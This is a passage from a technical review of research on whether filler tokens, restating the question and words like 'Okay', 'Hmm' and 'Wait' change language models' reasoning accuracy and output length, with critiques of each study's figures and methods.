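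Gains are hard to compare between models of different ability, because stronger models already solve more of the easy problems. Greenblatt tried to correct for this with a *time horizon*, which is how long a strong high-school contestant would take on problems that the model gets right half the time, as estimated by Opus 4.5. Once models were good enough to benefit from repeats of the problem, the repeats lengthened this horizon by a roughly constant factor of 1.3. The benefit from filler grew more gradually with ability and levelled off at the same factor.

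Whether filler helps may also depend on the kind of problem. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, which a network can work on all at once, while nested arithmetic has to be solved from the inside out. This difference could explain why DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 gained on multiplication and not on arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 gained about as much on both. Perhaps a model first needs to be able to do all the nested steps in one pass, and the extra parallel computation from filler then makes it more reliable.

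Some of the variation comes from the number of solved examples in the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tested their 17 types of filler on Qwen3-235B. At one filler length, 13 types lowered its multiplication accuracy when the prompt had no examples, but all 17 raised it when there were ten. The types that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with them. Solved examples may show the model that the filler is part of the format and doesn't need a response. That would explain some of the change, but not why the order of the types reversed.

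### When filler breaks the answer, or only seems to help

Some of the worst losses have little to do with reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues ran another Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B, on the multiplication problems with ten solved examples. It got 90.6% right with no filler and 1.5 points more with Fibonacci numbers as filler. It got none right with a list of animals, and did about as badly with fruits, colours and the NATO alphabet. It could still multiply, but the lists of words made it abandon the short answer format and write at great length. When the researchers mixed animals into the Fibonacci numbers, a quarter animals was enough to make its outputs so long that the server timed out.

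This is a harmful steering effect, in which meaningless words changed what the model wrote next. Something similar may have happened to Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests. Counting to 100 cut its arithmetic accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. Counting to 300 improved its score on the competition problems by seven points, and Greenblatt doesn't explain why the effects differed.

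Another bias works in the other direction and makes models look better than they are. Models sometimes ignore the instruction to answer immediately and write out their reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discard those outputs, which tends to remove the harder problems. Without a prefill, Opus 4.5 reasoned in 61% of its arithmetic outputs, and 67.4% of the rest were correct. Prefilling "Answer:" cut reasoning to under 1%, and accuracy fell to 57 or 58%, so about ten points of the apparent gain had come from selection. Opus 4.6 doesn't allow prefilling and reasoned in about 90% of its outputs, so its reported 30-point gain on arithmetic is best ignored.

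Even a real gain may not come from computation on the question. In one test, Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples. Counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question. The blocked filler couldn't process the question, so the gain may instead come from the changes in position and attention that inserting tokens also causes.

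It's hard to say how often this happens. Opus 4.5 lost most of its gain when the filler came before the question, so the gain probably depends on filler tokens that can attend to the question. A rise of three or four points from filler is therefore rather weak evidence for the computation explanation if nothing else is known about the model. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 are much stronger evidence.

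### Training models to use special tokens

If models can benefit from arbitrary filler without being trained to use it, training might help them benefit much more. In an early attempt, Goyal and colleagues trained models with a pause token, a new token with no meaning that gives the model extra positions before it has to answer. According to Brauer and colleagues' summary, models improved on a range of tests if their training included pause tokens from the start, while they were learning to predict text. Adding the tokens only in later fine-tuning gave mixed results.

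Ramji and colleagues compared pause tokens with their own reserved vocabulary of abstract tokens. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The token counts include both reasoning and answer.

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original, working written out in the answer | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Fine-tuned with pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
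| Abstract tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

Ramji and colleagues take the second row as confirmation that pause tokens don't work when they are added late. But the comparison puts pause tokens at a disadvantage, because the original model wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, while the pause model wrote 142, up to 128 of which were pauses. The pause model scored less than four points lower with almost no written working. The result shows that pauses are a poor substitute for written reasoning, but it is weak evidence on whether they are better than nothing. Memorization may also have helped all five versions, since MATH-500 comes from one of the collections that Greenblatt rejected because Opus 4.5 seemed to remember the answers.

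The abstract tokens did much better, but not with reinforcement learning alone. They seem to work more like shorthand than filler, because two tests suggest that the model's choice of tokens matters. Accuracy rose as the reserved vocabulary grew from one token, which the model can only repeat like a row of dots, to 64. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled a finished sequence before the model answered, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 90.6% to 82.8%. Shuffling the steps of ordinary written reasoning lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 92.6% to 81.6%.

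The shorthand has limits on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, the model with abstract tokens scored 24.4%, close to the 25.6% scored by the model with written reasoning. But it used 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract, so it must have written most of its working in ordinary text afterwards.

Baherwani and colleagues tried to improve Qwen3-235B's use of plain filler with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They gave the model solved examples covering all 17 types of filler and let it write its own filler before each answer. On multiplication, it soon settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits, and almost stopped using several other types. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts was only about one percentage point higher than with no filler.

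The training did not directly reward any type of filler. The model's preferences formed as a side effect of changes that training made to improve its answers. This is a small, clear case of the by-product explanation, because reinforcement learning gave the model strong habits about which meaningless words to write, even though those words had almost no effect on its accuracy.

### Compared with written reasoning

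Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of Greenblatt's competition problems with no extra tokens, 51.0% after counting to 300, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Counting to 300 therefore closed about an eighth of the gap between no extra tokens and written reasoning. Counting to 3,000, which takes thousands of tokens, did no better, at 50.2%. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems.

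Dots and numbers may also be better filler than words that models choose themselves. When *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* compared several kinds of filler on Opus 4.5, the worst was text the model wrote when told to "think out loud in vague terms" without mentioning the problem's numbers or operations.

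## Does restating the question help?

Repeating the question helps many models that have to answer immediately. Reasoning models often restate it themselves, but it is less clear what they gain from this. Like filler dots, a restatement gives the network extra positions for computation, but these positions also contain the facts of the problem. Most of the restatement's words are predictable from the question, so it adds very little serial depth. Any benefit must come from processing the same facts a second time, or from what the restatement leads the model to write next.

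### Why a second copy could help

A word problem might read, "A train leaves with 30 passengers in each of its 8 carriages, and 45 get off at the first stop. How many passengers did it leave with?" The answer is 240, and the 45 is a distraction. If the question were "How many stay on?", the 45 would matter and the answer would be 195.

The network processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so what it stores for "45" is the same whichever question follows. If the problem is repeated, the network processes "45" again with the first copy available, including the question. It can then store something more useful, such as that this number is irrelevant.

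In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) based a prompting method on this argument. When they gave LLaMA-2 a word problem twice, tokens in the second copy did attend to parts of the first copy that come later in the problem. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) applies the same idea to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The method feeds in a sentence twice and takes the embedding only from the second copy.

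Even without a restatement, the tokens of the question can attend to all the facts before them, and so can every token the model writes afterwards. In a short problem with the question at the end, this may well be enough. Restating the question should help more when the parts of a prompt come in an awkward order.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested such a case with 21 language models and four sets of multiple-choice questions about a passage. The models got 69.3% right when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and the answer options, which was hardly better than with no passage at all. In that order, the network processes the options before it has seen the passage. Ok and Lee also tested older models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, and there the order made almost no difference. BERT differs from current language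 models in many other ways, so this comparison isn't decisive, but two repairs support the same explanation:

- Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%.
- Ok and Lee also left the prompt in the awkward order and replaced the network's internal results for the options with those it had computed when the passage came first. This gained 6.0 points without adding a single token, so extra positions can't explain it.

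### Or is the second copy just closer to the answer?

A second copy also puts the question nearer to where the model answers. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports a case, in models that take both images and text, where this seems to matter more than the attention effect. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the question after the image and 27.0% with the question before it, on a strict measure that gives no credit for a group of related questions if one answer is wrong. The attention argument alone would predict the opposite, because the network can use the question while processing the image only if the question comes first.

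The network did process the image differently when the question came first, but the answer position attended only weakly to the question, which was hundreds of image tokens back. Abhinandan and colleagues confirmed this by blocking attention from the answer position to the question. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 5.6 points when the question came last and didn't fall at all when it came first, so the model was barely using direct attention to the question in that order. Putting the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss, and repeating the image as well did better than either single order.

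Restating the question at the start of a reasoning trace is unlikely to help by bringing the question closer to the answer, because the user's question is only a few tokens back and the answer may be thousands of tokens ahead. Restating it in the middle of a long trace is more likely to help in this way.

### Repeating the question in the prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran the broadest test of simple repetition in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They sent each prompt twice in a row to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and asked for an answer without reasoning. Repeating the prompt gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse results in none. They used a loose threshold for significance (a p-value below 0.1), but chance would produce only three or four wins.

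The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the attention argument. The largest gain was on a task designed to show the effect, in which a list of 50 names is followed by a request for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help. This differs from Opus 4.5's results on competition problems, where counting helped nearly as much as repeating the problem. The difference may be partly because Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods. DeepSeek V3 benefited from dots in experiments by Brauer and colleagues, whose prompts included solved examples with filler. Still, a second copy of the prompt helped under the same conditions where periods didn't, so its content probably mattered.

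Most of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step. Repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Chance alone would produce one or two improvements and about as many declines. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because written reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt.

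Xu and colleagues had found benefits even with step-by-step reasoning, but in older models. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, repeating the question raised scores on arithmetic problems by an average of 3.8 points when the model answered directly and 2.2 points when it reasoned first. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 at the time) improved in 71% of the experiments. Most of the exceptions were on tasks where it wasn't instructed to reason. On some of these it wrote out its reasoning anyway, perhaps because the datasets were in its training data.

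They also varied the wording of the repetition. These are ChatGPT's results on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems.

| Prompt | No instruction to reason | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Question once | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Question twice | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| Question, then "Read the question again:" and the question | 79.5% | 80.6% |

The plain second copy added only 0.3 and 0.6 points. The four-word instruction added more than a point on top of that. It contains no facts and takes hardly any computation, so the extra gain looks like steering. But the differences are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 0.3 points is about four of them.

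Xu and colleagues got the best results with two or three copies of the question, and accuracy declined with more. They suggest that when there are many copies, the model imitates the pattern and starts repeating the question instead of solving it.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question made no difference on three sets of factual questions, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD. But the experiment repeated only the question. If the question comes after a passage, the network doesn't process the passage again when the question is repeated, so the attention argument predicts little benefit.

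### Restatements that models write themselves

In all of these experiments, a person added the second copy. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, studied restatements that models write unprompted. They found one at the start of 71% to 86% of GSM8K traces, depending on which of three open models wrote them. Models also restate questions outside mathematics. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists "problem restatement" as a distinct type of sentence in reasoning traces, and its example is the start of a medical question about a woman with diabetes and an infected foot wound.

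To count restatements, Hao and colleagues trained a small classifier. It takes embeddings of the question and of the first 32 words of the trace, and estimates whether those words repeat the question. GPT-4.1 labelled the training examples. People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with over 96% of them. The classifier was right on 91% of new examples, which is good enough for a rough count.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's output, restated the question in 985 of its 1,319 GSM8K traces. It got 63.8% of those problems right, against 57.2% of the other 334. This 6.6-point difference doesn't show that restating helps, because the two groups contain different problems. The model may skip the restatement more often on problems that are hard for some other reason, such as an unusually long question. Hao and colleagues note that they didn't match the groups for difficulty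 and call the comparison descriptive.

### The Echo Likelihood Gap

Hao and colleagues also measured how much a restatement changes the probability of a trace. For a trace y of n tokens, they take the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question x and the tokens before it:

L(y) = (1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

They then cut off the restatement, calculate L again, and call the difference the Echo Likelihood Gap:

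ΔL = L(full trace) − L(trace without the restatement)

The gap averaged 2.52 for traces with correct answers and 2.44 for traces with wrong ones. A gap of 2.5 means that tokens in the full trace are typically about 12 times as probable as those in the cut one. Hao and colleagues describe the gap as probability that the model gives up to restate the question, and report that a larger gap goes with correct answers.

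Copied text is easy to predict, which alone can produce a positive gap. As an invented example, suppose a trace has 50 restated tokens with a log-probability of −0.05 each and 150 other tokens with −0.3 each. The full trace averages about −0.24, and the trace without the restatement averages −0.30. The gap is positive even though the restatement had no influence on anything after it.

The difference between correct and wrong answers is also small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. It is statistically significant when Hao and colleagues control for the length of the restatement (p = 0.022), but they do not control for the difficulty of the problem.

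Hao and colleagues also calculated a gap for only the part of the trace after the restatement, which avoids the averaging problem. This gap measures how much more predictable that part becomes when the restatement comes before it. Here the order reverses, and the gap is larger for wrong answers (1.29) than for correct ones (1.14). If restatements worked by making good reasoning more likely, you'd expect a larger gap for correct answers. They suggest that a restatement can also make the model more confident in a flawed line of reasoning.

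The Echo Likelihood Gap is weak evidence that restating helps, because it may not measure the effect of restating. The text that Hao and colleagues removed averaged about 219 tokens, but in training data they made later, a restatement added only about 39 tokens per trace. The removed text therefore probably included some of the solution, and a trace missing its first steps would naturally look improbable. The spread of the values is also odd. A quarter of the traces had no restatement, so their gap is zero by definition. Those zeros would make the standard deviation at least 1.4, but the reported one is below 0.8.

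### Sending a failing model back to the question

The experiment on failed traces is better evidence. Hao and colleagues took GSM8K problems that a model had got wrong, chose a trace that didn't restate the question, and cut it off halfway. They then had the model continue, either directly from that point or after they inserted the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:".

| Model | Correct after simply continuing | Correct after the phrase |
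|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, without reasoning training | 10.6% | 10.6% |

A second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds by luck, so an experiment that starts from failures can easily mislead. The first column controls for this, since both versions continue from the same half-trace with the same settings and random seeds. The gains of 10.4 and 7.9 points are therefore in addition to what another attempt alone achieves.

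But the test had no control with a neutral phrase. Something like "now I need to continue carefully:" might have corrected as many answers, so it's hard to know whether looking back at the question was what helped. The inserted phrase also contains no facts from the problem. It only makes the model likely to restate them, in the middle of a trace rather than at the start. Since the test included only failures, it can't measure how often the same interruption would make the model fail a problem it would otherwise have solved.

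The experiment supports the steering explanation. A short phrase changed what two reasoning models wrote next, and they solved more problems as a result. The phrase had no effect on the base model, perhaps because that model hadn't learned to act on such a phrase. The experiment doesn't show whether the restatement at the start of a normal trace helps.

### Is the attention pattern a cause?

Hao and colleagues propose that restating refocuses the model's attention. They measured how strongly answer tokens attend to the start of the model's own output, where a restatement would be, and found that this attention was stronger in correct traces. The difference was clearest in layers 7 to 18. Attention to the user's original question was much less useful for telling correct traces from wrong ones.

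Their own figures for the last layer make it doubtful that restating is responsible:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace with a restatement | 13.7% | 10.5% |
| Trace without one | 13.3% | 9.9% |

The difference between correct and wrong answers is over three percentage points in both rows, while a restatement adds only about half a point. Attention to the start of the trace seems to be a sign that the solution is going well, whatever the trace starts with. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which attention stays on a few important points in correct solutions and is more scattered in wrong ones. But Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Thought Anchors* that attention weights don't necessarily show causation.

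### Training models to restate

Hao and colleagues built two methods on their findings. The first is supervised fine-tuning on traces that begin with a restatement. They collected correct solutions to GSM8K training problems from a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, and had the model edit each solution into two versions, one with an opening restatement and one without. Since the rest of the reasoning was meant to stay the same, comparing the two is the most direct test of an opening restatement. The table gives accuracy after training on each version, with the one without restatements first.

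| Model | GSM8K | MathQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.8% → 94.2% | 47.0% → 58.8% | 1.8% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3% → 93.1% | 51.8% → 53.7% | 5.0% → 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.5% → 78.2% | 31.4% → 34.8% | 0.8% → 3.0% |

Restating the question gave better results in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the dataset it was trained on, although under a more lenient scoring rule it does about equally well there with and without restating.

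The MATH column isn't a credible measure of mathematical ability. In experiments by Ramji and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 82.4% on a sample of the same competition problems, so scores of 10% or less probably mean that the scoring program rejected most answers because of their format. The large MathQA gain may have a similar cause. The remaining gains, about three points on GSM8K for the two Qwen models, are useful. No version replaced the restatement with 39 tokens of other text, so extra computation could in principle explain some of the gain.

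The second method needs no training. After the model has written some reasoning, the software adds a reminder to look back at the question and repeats the question, and then the model continues. On two sets of competition problems, this did better than inserting words such as "So" and "Hmm" under the same length limit. Hao and colleagues tested it on only one small model, and one of the sets, the 2024 AIME, has just 30 problems.

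### Do reasoning models already supply the second copy?

The words a model generates come after the whole prompt, so the network can relate the options to the passage as it writes. This would explain why repeating the prompt helps so little once a model reasons first. It also fits Ok and Lee's finding that step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop caused by the awkward order from 14.7 points to 7.5.

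But written reasoning may make a second copy unnecessary even if it contains no restatement. When a model writes "30 × 8 = 240" for the train problem, it has already used the question to pick out the relevant facts. The comparison by Leviathan and colleagues can't separate these possibilities. They also told the models to think step by step, and most of those models had no special training to reason. A better test would stop a reasoning model from restating the question and then see whether repeating the prompt starts to help. Leviathan and colleagues suggest training a reasoning model on repeated prompts to see if it learns to leave out its own repetition. This could save time, because a model processes text in the prompt faster than it writes the same text.

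Even if restating the question helps in this way, models may not have learned to do it for that reason. Some developers chose example traces that begin with understanding the problem, and a model trained on those would restate the question whether or not doing so helped.

Restating the question probably matters less than some other parts of a trace. Bogdan and colleagues replaced individual sentences in 20 traces from a small reasoning model and let it finish each one 100 times. Sentences that make a plan or express doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that recall facts or details of the problem. The LessWrong post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* found that in legal reasoning, hiding facts of the case from the model mainly affected the sentences that restate those facts. This suggests the model was mostly copying the evidence, at least early in the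 trace.

Returning to the question can even be wasteful. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question and keeps rechecking if its reasoning leads to a different answer. They estimated the guess by making models answer immediately 64 times. Traces were 21% to 43% longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

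In a further experiment, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a small reasoning model reached its first answer. The text it wrote after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. On the 2024 AIME, the average output fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, and the model solved one more problem. Anything the model had restated in its own trace remained, and this was apparently enough to finish the problem.

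## What do words like "Okay", "Hmm" and "Wait" change?

These words mostly change how much a model writes, and especially how often it goes back over its own work. A different opener can make the rest of a trace several times longer or shorter. Accuracy usually changes much less, but on hard problems the wrong opener can lower a model's score by a large fraction.

### Long openers and short openers

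In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) took one small model trained on R1's output and compared its shortest and longest responses to the MATH-500 problems. The 100 shortest averaged about 260 tokens and tended to start with "To" or "First". The 100 longest averaged over 24,000 tokens and tended to start with "Okay" or "Alright".

The link between openers and response length doesn't by itself show that the opener matters, because the long responses probably belong to harder problems. In a more direct test, every trace started with "To" and the model wrote the rest. This made the output 5.4 times shorter on average across four sets of maths, science and programming problems, and 3.3 times shorter with a larger model from the same family.

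The traces that began with "To" went straight through the solution, without the planning and repeated checking of the normal ones. Accuracy fell to 60% of its usual level in the smaller model and 68% in the larger one, so a model that normally solved half the problems would solve about a third.

Distilled models, which are trained on another model's output, start their traces with one of very few words. In the three that Liu and colleagues tested, the same four words began at least 92% of traces on each of four sets of problems, including programming and logic. The first token therefore nearly amounts to a choice between a long trace and a short one, made before the model has written anything about the problem.

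Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, call this kind of choice a "fork in the road", where several continuations are reasonable and the preceding text doesn't determine which one to take. The example traces used in fine-tuning show which branch someone took but not why, so the model may learn to choose by irrelevant cues.

They tested this on a puzzle in which the model has to find a path through a graph. At the start, two branches look equally good, but only one leads to the target. After long fine-tuning, the model was very confident in its first step whether that step was right or wrong. When the training solutions ran backwards from the target, which removes the choice, the model learned to solve the puzzle almost perfectly.

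A more realistic version used grade-school maths problems, with half the training solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, the model learned to strongly prefer ordinary language for some new problems and Python for others. When each problem came with both kinds, its preferences stayed balanced.

Nguyen and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a few first tokens dominant, and that sampling more evenly among those tokens recovered some solutions the model had become unlikely to write. If the same holds for distilled models, their choice between "Okay" and "To" may partly reflect fine-tuning rather than how much reasoning the problem needs.

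### How one word can matter 200 tokens later

Liu and colleagues swapped only the first token of existing traces and kept the next 199 tokens the same. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, this often had a very large effect on their length.

| Problems | Change to the first token | Tokens still to come | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | "Okay" or "Alright" → "To" | 1,461 → 419 | 88.6% → 86.3% |
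| GSM8K | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 48 → 510 | 74.1% → 75.4% |
| MATH-500 | "Okay" or "Alright" → "To" | 3,343 → 1,968 | 78.5% → 76.4% |
| MATH-500 | "To" or "First" → "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |

(The starting accuracies differ because the second and fourth rows include only traces with a short opener that still reached 200 tokens, which probably means harder problems.)

After "Okay", the model wrote ten times as much on the grade-school problems and its accuracy rose by 1.3 points, compared with eight points on the competition problems. With between 49 and 199 tokens kept fixed, adding a long opener raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 7 to 20 points across all three models. So the effect on accuracy is small only when the model can solve most of the problems without much checking.

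Changing a long opener to a short one did less damage, at most 4.5 points on the same problems. One likely reason is that the model still wrote well over 1,000 more tokens afterwards, because the text already written was in the slower style. Traces that had begun with "To" or "First" had only about 240 to 350 tokens left, so they had much more room to improve.

In one example, a pet shop owner makes 50 cents on each goldfish and is 45% short of the price of a 100-dollar tank. When the opener, 200 tokens before the end of the fixed part of the trace, was "Okay", the 7-billion-parameter model wrote another 659 tokens after the fixed part, including a check that 55% of 100 dollars is 55 dollars. With "First" in place of "Okay", it wrote 224 tokens and reached the same answer, 110 goldfish. Much of the extra text after "Okay" was in passages beginning with "Wait".

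Liu and colleagues then looked for where in a trace the opener affects the model's predictions. At each position, they compared the model's next-token probabilities when the trace began with "First" and when it began with "Okay", keeping the text in between the same. The probabilities were almost identical at most positions. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference, and these positions also attended more strongly to the first token.

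Blocking attention to the first token at the sensitive positions closed 51% to 96% of the length gap between "First" and "Okay" on the two maths sets. Blocking it at every third position, which affects far more of the trace, closed less of the gap. (On programming problems, where openers matter less, the sensitive positions weren't reliably better targets.)

In another test, the trace still opened with "First", but at the sensitive positions the software sampled the next token from the probabilities the model would have had if the trace had opened with "Okay". The software did this at fewer than one position in ten, yet the traces became 3.7 to 7.9 times longer. Opening with "Okay" and using the probabilities for "First" at those positions made traces 53% to 90% shorter.

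This is strong evidence for the steering explanation. "First" and "Okay" take the same amount of computation, and most of the difference between them comes from a few places where the text could continue in different ways. The opener seems to influence which continuation the model produces there. Liu and colleagues suggest that a word can gain this influence by often appearing with long reasoning in the training data. All three of their models learned from R1, so the details may differ in other model families.

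### Adding "Wait" and banning it

Experiments with hesitation words seem to contradict each other. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing along with s1, a model they fine-tuned on only about 1,000 example traces. When the model is about to end its reasoning, budget forcing adds "Wait" instead to make it continue, in the hope that more reasoning will give better answers.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, did the opposite with NoWait, a method that makes it nearly impossible for the model to write any of 17 words. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also very common words such as "but", "now" and "other".

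Researchers ran both kinds of experiment on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Lin and colleagues added a single "Wait" after it had finished, and Wang and colleagues applied the ban. The table compares each result with the same researchers' measurement of the normal model.

| Change | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "Wait" once | 76.7% → 76.2% | 13,627 → 13,869 | 65.8% → 64.6% | 15,852 → 16,010 |
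| Ban "wait" and similar words | 73.3% → 71.3% | 14,142 → 11,907 | 66.7% → 68.0% | 15,240 → 10,548 |

Neither change moved accuracy by more than two percentage points. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and the NoWait figures come from five runs, so a difference of two points equals three of the 150 attempts.

Results were similar when Lin and colleagues added "Wait" to four models on four benchmarks. Accuracy never moved by more than 1.2 points, and it fell in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Adding "Wait" two or three times sometimes made results worse. These findings show that another "Wait" doesn't reliably improve a reasoning model. They don't show that budget forcing was useless for s1, because these models already reason at length and s1 had learned from far fewer examples.

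Reasoning more carefully throughout the trace did help somewhat, and it seems to help more than adding a second check at the end. Lin and colleagues measured how a model's internal activity differs between short and long traces, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for long traces at every token. A moderate shift raised accuracy by about 1.5 points on average. QwQ-32B, for example, went from 65.8% to 71.2% on the 2025 AIME, and its output grew from about 15,900 tokens to 17,300.

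NoWait shortened the output of three text models by 13% to 31% on three maths competitions. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 27% to 51%, includes models that work with images and video, whose accuracy sometimes fell further. On one visual reasoning test, the output of Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

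Some of the gains may come from the token limit. Wang and colleagues count a trace as wrong if it is still unfinished after 32,768 tokens, so a method that shortens traces can raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

With the NoWait ban, models still reason and check their work, but they check it less often. In one example from Wang and colleagues' paper, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times without the ban. With the ban, it rejected one false solution, tested the remaining numbers in both original equations and stopped. When Wang and colleagues instead used a prompt meant to make QwQ-32B skip its reasoning, its score on the 2025 AIME dropped from 66.7% to 40.0%.

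This resolves most of the apparent conflict between the two methods. NoWait removes many unnecessary checks, while adding "Wait" usually makes the model recheck an answer that was already right or that it can't correct. Both methods change the length much more than the accuracy.

The rest of the conflict probably comes from differences in training. Wang and colleagues also applied NoWait to three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason mainly by imitating larger ones. These lost more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME, while Qwen3-32B, which had gone through reinforcement learning, scored about the same as before. A model that learned to check its work by imitating examples may depend more on the exact words that introduced checks in those examples. The three models' smaller size could also have contributed.

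### Can a model check its work without these words?

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) banned a wider set of about 30 words, including "Okay", "I", "we", "Let" and "Maybe". They tested two distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each response contained any checking. The larger model still checked its work in many responses. In one response, it found a contradiction and continued, "There must be a mistake in my understanding."

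Simply telling the models to avoid the words worked less predictably. It sometimes made "wait" more frequent than with no instruction at all.

The ban had mixed effects on accuracy. The larger model gained two or three points on two broad reasoning tests and on the 2024 AIME, but lost 1.7 on GSM8K. The smaller one fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on the AIME. But these experiments stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. When Lin and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with a much higher limit, it scored 52.5% on the AIME with responses of about 12,000 tokens, compared with the 21.6% that Yu and colleagues measured. The 4,096-token limit probably cut off most of its AIME solutions, so this result can't show whether hesitation words help on hard problems.

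Yu and colleagues also banned equally long lists of other words, to see whether the effect was specific to hesitation words. Accuracy was lower with these bans in every comparison. The random list was a rather unfair control because it contained "first", "total", "value" and "result", which are useful in a maths solution. But a second list, matched to the hesitation words for frequency, gave similar results. These results suggest that models can replace "Hmm" and "Wait" more easily than ordinary words.

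*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite, but its experiment also suppressed ordinary words. Hwang, Heo and colleagues identified the words that begin a paragraph more often in wrong traces than in right ones, then suppressed those most typical of wrong traces. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B. The suppressed words for the distilled model included "But", "In" and "If". Those for QwQ-32B were "Alternatively", "The", "In", "If" and "This", without "Wait". A model that can't write "The" might well lose a few points for reasons unrelated to doubt.

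Rewriting the trace can also remove doubt, without banning words. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took traces that had led nine models to correct answers, changed them at various points, and let each model continue from its own altered trace. For one of the changes, another model paraphrased everything up to that point.

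The rewriting cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from the usual 15% or so to 7%, and the models stayed close to that level when they continued. In seven of the nine models, the traces became 22% to 62% shorter. Accuracy stayed high overall, but rewriting lowered it more consistently than any other change did, including inserting false statements.

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover from errors. They may be right, but rewriting traces to remove doubt also changes the opener. In their example, the opening "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" becomes "To solve this problem". Liu and colleagues found that changing "Okay" to "To" shortens traces even when the rest of the text stays the same, so some of the effect could come from the first word rather than the missing doubt.

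### How often does a second look change the answer?

These words rarely change a model's answer once it has one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that gave a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer in a trace with the one before it.

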